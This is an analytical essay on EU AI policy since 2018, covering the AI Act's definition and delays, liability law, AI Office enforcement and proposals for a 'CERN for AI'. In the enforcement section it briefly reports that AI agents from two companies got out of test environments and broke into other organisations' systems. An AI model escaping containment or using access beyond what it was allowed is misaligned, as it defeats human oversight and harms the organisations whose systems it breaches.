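A loose definition of AI does little harm in a strategy, but the definition in a law determines who faces duties and fines. The 2018 definition was circular because it relied on "intelligent behaviour". In 2019 the expert group instead described a process in which a system perceives its environment through data, interprets the data, reasons about it and chooses the best action for a given goal. This definition was no longer circular, but it still suited a robot better than a program that only produces a score.

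The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. Such a list gives companies certainty, but "statistical approaches" could cover much ordinary software, and any list of techniques goes out of date.

The AI Act's final definition of an AI system closely follows that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It describes a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The definition keeps the 2018 ideas of autonomy, goals and an environment, but replaces intelligence with inference. What counts as an AI system remains uncertain enough that the Commission had to publish separate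 guidelines on it.

### How much of this began in 2018?

In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal, the Commission acknowledged the link to the guidelines, describing the requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the expert group's work. The White Paper, the intermediate step, compared the guidelines' seven requirements with existing law and found that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. This was the review that the Commission had promised "if necessary".

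After the guidelines were finished, Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission, which had written the 2018 communication, tested the assessment list but did not announce a bill. Von der Leyen pledged to legislate three months later, in front of a Parliament that had been asking for legislation on robots since 2017. Other parts of the Act have different origins. The assessment of systems before sale comes from EU product safety law, and the chapter on general-purpose models comes from the negotiations after 2021.

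The 2018 communication therefore contributed much to the content of the high-risk duties but rather little to the decision to have a law. Von der Leyen's Commission would probably still have proposed an act without the guidelines, perhaps later and with a different list of duties, whereas the guidelines could easily have stayed voluntary for years without her pledge.

### The liability work

The Commission had promised two documents on liability by mid-2019. It published the report on gaps in safety and liability law with the White Paper, more than half a year late, and seems never to have published the guidance on the Product Liability Directive. In November 2019, an expert group had concluded that existing rules gave victims basic protection, but that complex and opaque systems could make compensation harder to obtain.

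In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. The first, a new Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, for instance for a job applicant whom a biased system had rejected. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has therefore only partly addressed BEUC's 2018 complaint that the Commission had made no commitment to update liability law. People injured by a defective AI product have stronger rights, but those who suffer discrimination still depend on national rules about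 fault.

### The Act in late 2026

Most of the duties that came from the guidelines do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponing them took effect six days before that date. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

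The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, gives late technical standards and slow preparation by member states as the reasons. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply, so the duties are much harder to meet without one. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one of the standards by October 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) notes that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

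The omnibus also softened parts of the Act. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. The definition of "safety component" now excludes systems meant only for convenience or better performance. The Commission can limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection. But the omnibus also added the ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

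Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only postponed the problem. She is right that the core duties survive, but the delay is a real concession because the high-risk duties first apply more than eight years after the guidelines.

Enforcement has begun instead with general-purpose models, which the expert group barely considered. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must address several risks, including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand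 enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The expert group had reduced a similar long-term risk to a footnote in 2019.

The first cases concern this kind of loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

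The companies may have a defence in the Act's research exemption, because both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the law applies to them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

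## Did the plan for research centres lead to a "CERN for AI"?

The plan led to networks of existing laboratories, and the EU still had no "CERN for AI" in December 2026. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where European governments have pooled money since 1954 for machines that none of them could easily build alone. Researchers were already asking for an AI equivalent when the Commission wrote the 2018 communication. The Commission began using the comparison only in 2024, for schemes that have little in common with CERN.

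### What the Commission funded

In 2018 the Commission promised to strengthen AI excellence centres "across Europe" and encourage them to form networks, but it did not propose a central laboratory. This approach suited its powers, because it could give grants to existing institutes but could not found an intergovernmental body by itself. France had also just announced its own AI institutes.

The money came from a €50 million call under Horizon 2020. The Commission chose four networks, which started work in September 2020 with about €12 million each:

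- AI4Media, on AI in the media and its effects on society;
- ELISE, on machine learning;
- HumanE-AI-Net, on AI that works alongside people;
- TAILOR, on trustworthy AI that combines learning, optimisation and reasoning.

Another project, VISION, received about €2 million to coordinate them. The grants paid for joint research, exchanges and training, but each partner's share was small. HumanE-AI-Net had about 50 partners, so an equal split over three years would have given each of them about €80,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. That is enough for laboratories to get to know each other's work, but too little to buy large computers or outbid an American company for a scientist.

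Work on the AI-on-demand platform started earlier, in January 2019, when a consortium of about 80 partners led by the French company Thales began building it under the name AI4EU, with about €20 million from Horizon 2020. Five years later, the European Court of Auditors still listed the platform, testing facilities and data spaces among the EU-funded infrastructure that had been slow to start.

### What researchers wanted instead

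On 24 April 2018, the day before the Commission published its strategy, a group of machine learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). They wanted an intergovernmental institute with large sites in several countries, modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. They argued that Europe was losing its best people to American companies and universities, and that only outstanding posts in outstanding groups would keep them. Governments did not create the institute, and ELLIS became a scientific society instead. It selects its research units on merit, and they raise most of their own money.

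A broader group, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), followed on 18 June. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) announced it in a press release, *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*. CLAIRE's founders wanted to support every branch of AI, including automated reasoning and robotics, in every part of Europe, whereas ELLIS had concentrated on machine learning.

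Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek's *A European Vision for AI* proposes a design with three layers. Laboratories across Europe would form a network and agree on research questions. Some of them would become centres of excellence and lead their regions. A new central hub would provide what no single laboratory could afford, including a large data and computer centre, robotics laboratories and test sites for self-driving vehicles and farming. The hub would have technicians and programmers but no permanent scientists, and researchers would visit for limited periods.

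That last feature was meant to address a common worry that hubs drain talent from universities that need it to teach students and work with local firms. It also resembles CERN's arrangement, since most of the physicists who use CERN's machines are employed elsewhere. Hoos and colleagues wanted to copy CERN's shared research agenda and its value as a "trademark" that makes a small laboratory's work more visible, but not its dependence on one experimental facility. They also wanted much closer ties with industry.

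CLAIRE supported the Commission's strategy but thought networks alone would fail. CLAIRE's *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, written in response to two articles in The Economist that September, strongly endorsed the "general direction" of the 2018 communication and called for a hub with "the impact and recognition of CERN". The Economist had predicted that the Commission would eventually announce a loose research network with no central hub, as it did in the Horizon 2020 call.

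A network can start quickly, use existing people and buildings, and give many countries a share. A hub can concentrate equipment and attention, but governments have to agree on where to put it. CLAIRE tried to combine the two. Its hub would have worked well for shared experiments and test facilities but poorly for training very large models, which takes a stable team working together for months. In 2018 few people in European policy expected such models to matter as much as they soon did.

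### From lighthouse to gigafactories

By February 2020 the Commission had come to partly agree with CLAIRE. It conceded in the White Paper that Europe's research centres were fragmented and that none had the scale to compete with the world's leading institutes, and it proposed a "lighthouse centre" to coordinate them and attract investment and talent. According to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020), CLAIRE saw considerable potential in the idea and asked for large-scale data and computing facilities, politically neutral criteria for choosing the site, and a design that would not permanently move talent "from where it is needed most".

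The Commission never built the centre. It kept the name "lighthouse" for further networks under Horizon Europe, such as the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which links institutes in several countries.

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, CLAIRE argued in *AI made in Europe* that EU investment in AI had mostly failed because the Commission had funded many modest projects in the "mistaken belief" that coordination would add up to large effects. The group now wanted publicly owned computing infrastructure on a scale that did not exist in Europe, and said that nine EU governments supported its vision. CLAIRE was asking for money for its own field, so it was not neutral, but the size of the Horizon 2020 grants supports its main complaint.

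Ursula von der Leyen adopted the comparison in July 2024, when she sought a second term as Commission president and promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. EUbusiness reported the promise alongside a call for "AI factories", smaller computing centres attached to EU supercomputers, for which the EU offered nearly €1 billion, to be matched by member states. In Paris in February 2025, she instead described the AI gigafactories in her InvestAI plan as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI".

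The Commission has since pursued the two ideas separately. The research council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that funds research on AI and on its use in other sciences. It is supposed to bring together computing power, data and researchers, who stay at their own institutions. In effect it is a larger version of the 2018 network model, with better access to computers. The Commission also set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to give scientists access to computing power, including reserved time in the gigafactories.

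### The call for gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, opened the competition on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. Operators would train and run AI models there. According to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should be in at least seven member states and open within 18 months of selection.

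The headline sum is about €30 billion, though much less than that is certain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the intended split as €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors.

| Source of money | Sum sought | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| EU budget from 2028 | €4 billion | Depends on a budget not yet adopted |
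| Member states | At least €5 billion, to match the EU | Partly pledged |
| Private investors | About €20 billion | Depends on the bids |

The firm EU commitment is therefore about 3% of the headline figure. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the consortium pays to build the site and that public bodies promise to buy computing time once it is running. The EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU will buy at most €510 million of computing time. The participating states must at least match the EU's purchases. These promises guarantee part of the consortium's future income, which helps it borrow.

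The rest has to come from other customers, who need not be European. The tender allows large American cloud companies to be anchor customers, and the services they run may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees a contradiction here, since the EU wants the gigafactories partly to depend less on those companies. Stan adds that the chips will come from America too. Accepting American cloud companies as anchor customers may be the only way to fill the sites in their first years, but it makes the sites harder to describe as a public research facility.

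Governments have been slower than the timetable required. Eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their budgets, but kept the deadline for the three larger sites at 3 December 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The original plan was to choose all the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working by mid-2028, which now looks tight for the smaller sites.

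### Is any of them a CERN?

CERN has one main site. Its member states joined by ratifying a convention and pay contributions that depend on national income. The convention requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. None of the EU schemes has all four features.

| Scheme | One site | Membership by treaty | Pooled public money | Open results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020 networks | No | No, fixed-term grants | EU grants only | Mostly, under EU open access rules |
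| RAISE pilot | No, virtual | No | Mainly EU grants | Mostly, under EU open access rules |
| AI gigafactories | No, up to seven | No, a purchasing agreement | About a third of the planned total | Not their purpose; they sell computing time |

The gigafactories come closest to CERN in scale, but their purpose is the least like CERN's. CERN's members own its machines and use them for a common research programme. A gigafactory belongs to a consortium that has to earn a return, and its customers may use it to train competing products.

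EuroHPC's supercomputers are a better match for CERN, although the Commission did not choose them for the comparison. Countries join EuroHPC as participating states and share the cost of machines, and scientists apply for time on them. It has installed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories. But EuroHPC is not a research centre like CERN, because it provides machines to researchers elsewhere and does not run a joint research programme in AI.

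### The Italian campaign

The most active campaign for a real laboratory now comes from Italy, and its organisers define it partly by contrast with the gigafactories. In August 2026, Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) reported that the physicist Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, had launched the idea of a European CERN for AI. Contucci, Parisi and colleagues (2025) had already made the proposal in *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, which they presented at a round table in Bologna on 9 October 2025. The manifesto's signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in machine learning.

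Contucci and colleagues call for a scientific institution, not "an industrial infrastructure". It would concentrate on understanding how AI works and what its risks are. They compare this work with thermodynamics, which explained the steam engine and improved it. The institution would have a small permanent staff, visiting researchers, a physical hub and growing computing resources. A non-profit legal form, an independent scientific board and several sources of funding would protect it from companies and politicians.

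The two language versions of the manifesto differ on open results. The Italian text, *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull’Intelligenza Artificiale*, gives priority to open-source development without conditions, while the English one does so only "when it does not endanger the public". CERN never had to make this exception, because criminals cannot use a measurement of a particle. A public laboratory working on advanced AI would sometimes have good reason to keep a model closed, so it could not fully copy CERN's openness.

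The idea has political support in Italy. The country's national academy held a debate on it, *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), on 26 February. According to the academy's account, *L’Accademia dei Lincei e il Ministero dell’Università e della Ricerca promuovono*, the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, gave her full support and promised to promote a European research programme in Brussels. The account mentions no offer of money. In June, Parisi called the centre a "democratic necessity" in a conversation with the opposition leader Elly Schlein, according to the headline of La Repubblica's *Il Nobel Parisi dialoga con Schlein*. The University of Perugia organised an international conference on the subject in Gubbio in September (Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026)).

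Supporters of a "CERN for AI" disagree about what it should be. Attardi (2025), in *finanziamento ricerca innovativa*, wants an institute run by its researchers, independent of the Commission and with a stable annual budget. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, wants a federation of local, regional and European infrastructure under shared public control. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, dal Cern europeo a un ecosistema per la manifattura* (2026) emphasises turning research into industrial applications. These would be three organisations with different budgets, which makes a founding treaty harder to write, even though the shared name helps to collect signatures.

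### Does AI research need a CERN?

Physicists share an accelerator because nobody can divide a 27-kilometre ring among universities. AI researchers can work on computers anywhere, and Hoos and colleagues conceded in 2018 that their field had less need for a single facility. CLAIRE replied in 2023 that the largest models had changed this, because training one takes enormous computing power in one system. That justifies a large shared computer but not a laboratory around it, since scientists can use the computer from home. The case for a laboratory depends on what people gain from working together. The manifesto is stronger on this point than CLAIRE's original plan, because it includes permanent researchers and engineers.

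At the Lincei debate, Parisi himself described how research had moved from the public sphere to companies since 2015, with a loss of democratic oversight. A public institute bound by civil service pay and annual budgets would struggle to catch up with industry. CLAIRE responded that when the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome, governments launched a public effort so that the knowledge would not belong to one firm. In fact, the public project began in 1990 and Celera started in 1998, so governments were defending a lead, whereas in AI they would be starting from behind. The genome was also a fixed target, while AI models go out of date within months.

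The case for a public laboratory is stronger if it does not try to win that race. Companies have weaker incentives to study why models work, publish evidence of their dangers or develop methods that need less computing power. A few hundred good researchers could contribute a lot in these areas. The manifesto tends to favour this approach, but Contucci and colleagues also want Europe to "match the state-of-the-art elsewhere", which a small institute using borrowed computers is unlikely to do.

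The hardest problem is political, because every government prefers to host the centre and few want to pay for one in another country. When the Commission asked for informal expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. Portugal has since prepared a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). Five companies, including Nokia and Telia, are preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The EU plans up to seven sites, which avoids disappointing most of the bidders but gives up the idea of a single centre.

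CERN's founders also faced rivalry over the site. They chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem, and the project survived, so such rivalry need not end a project. But they had only a dozen governments to satisfy, and their machine had to be built in one place. Tremolada writes in *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* that earlier attempts at an AI equivalent lacked a headquarters, a common budget and unified governance. He asks who will pay and who will give up some scientific sovereignty. No government has publicly answered both questions.

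### How much of this goes back to 2018?

The debate over a "CERN for AI" began before the 2018 communication. The list of articles in CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* starts in 2017 and includes an OECD Forum piece from January 2018 with the phrase in its title. The communication gave researchers a plan to respond to, and Hoos and colleagues presented CLAIRE as a specific way to carry it out. Its clearest effect was on the form of funding. The Commission chose networks in 2018, paid for them from 2020 and returned to a similar design with RAISE. Critics then used the modest results of this approach as their main argument for a central institution.

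The gigafactories grew out of a different initiative, EuroHPC, which the Commission had proposed in January 2018, three months before the communication. At that time the Commission saw data as the scarce resource and computers as supporting infrastructure. The hub that CLAIRE planned that year was to hold datasets, robots and test sites as well as computers, and CLAIRE's founders named talent as the limiting factor. By 2023 CLAIRE was putting computing power first, and in 2026 EuroHPC defined a gigafactory mainly by its number of chips.

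This change of view could be as temporary as the last one. Open Future points out that the EU is betting on future European demand for computing sites of this kind and size, and is steering European AI in that direction by building them. The Bologna manifesto makes the opposite bet, on new models that need less data and computing power.
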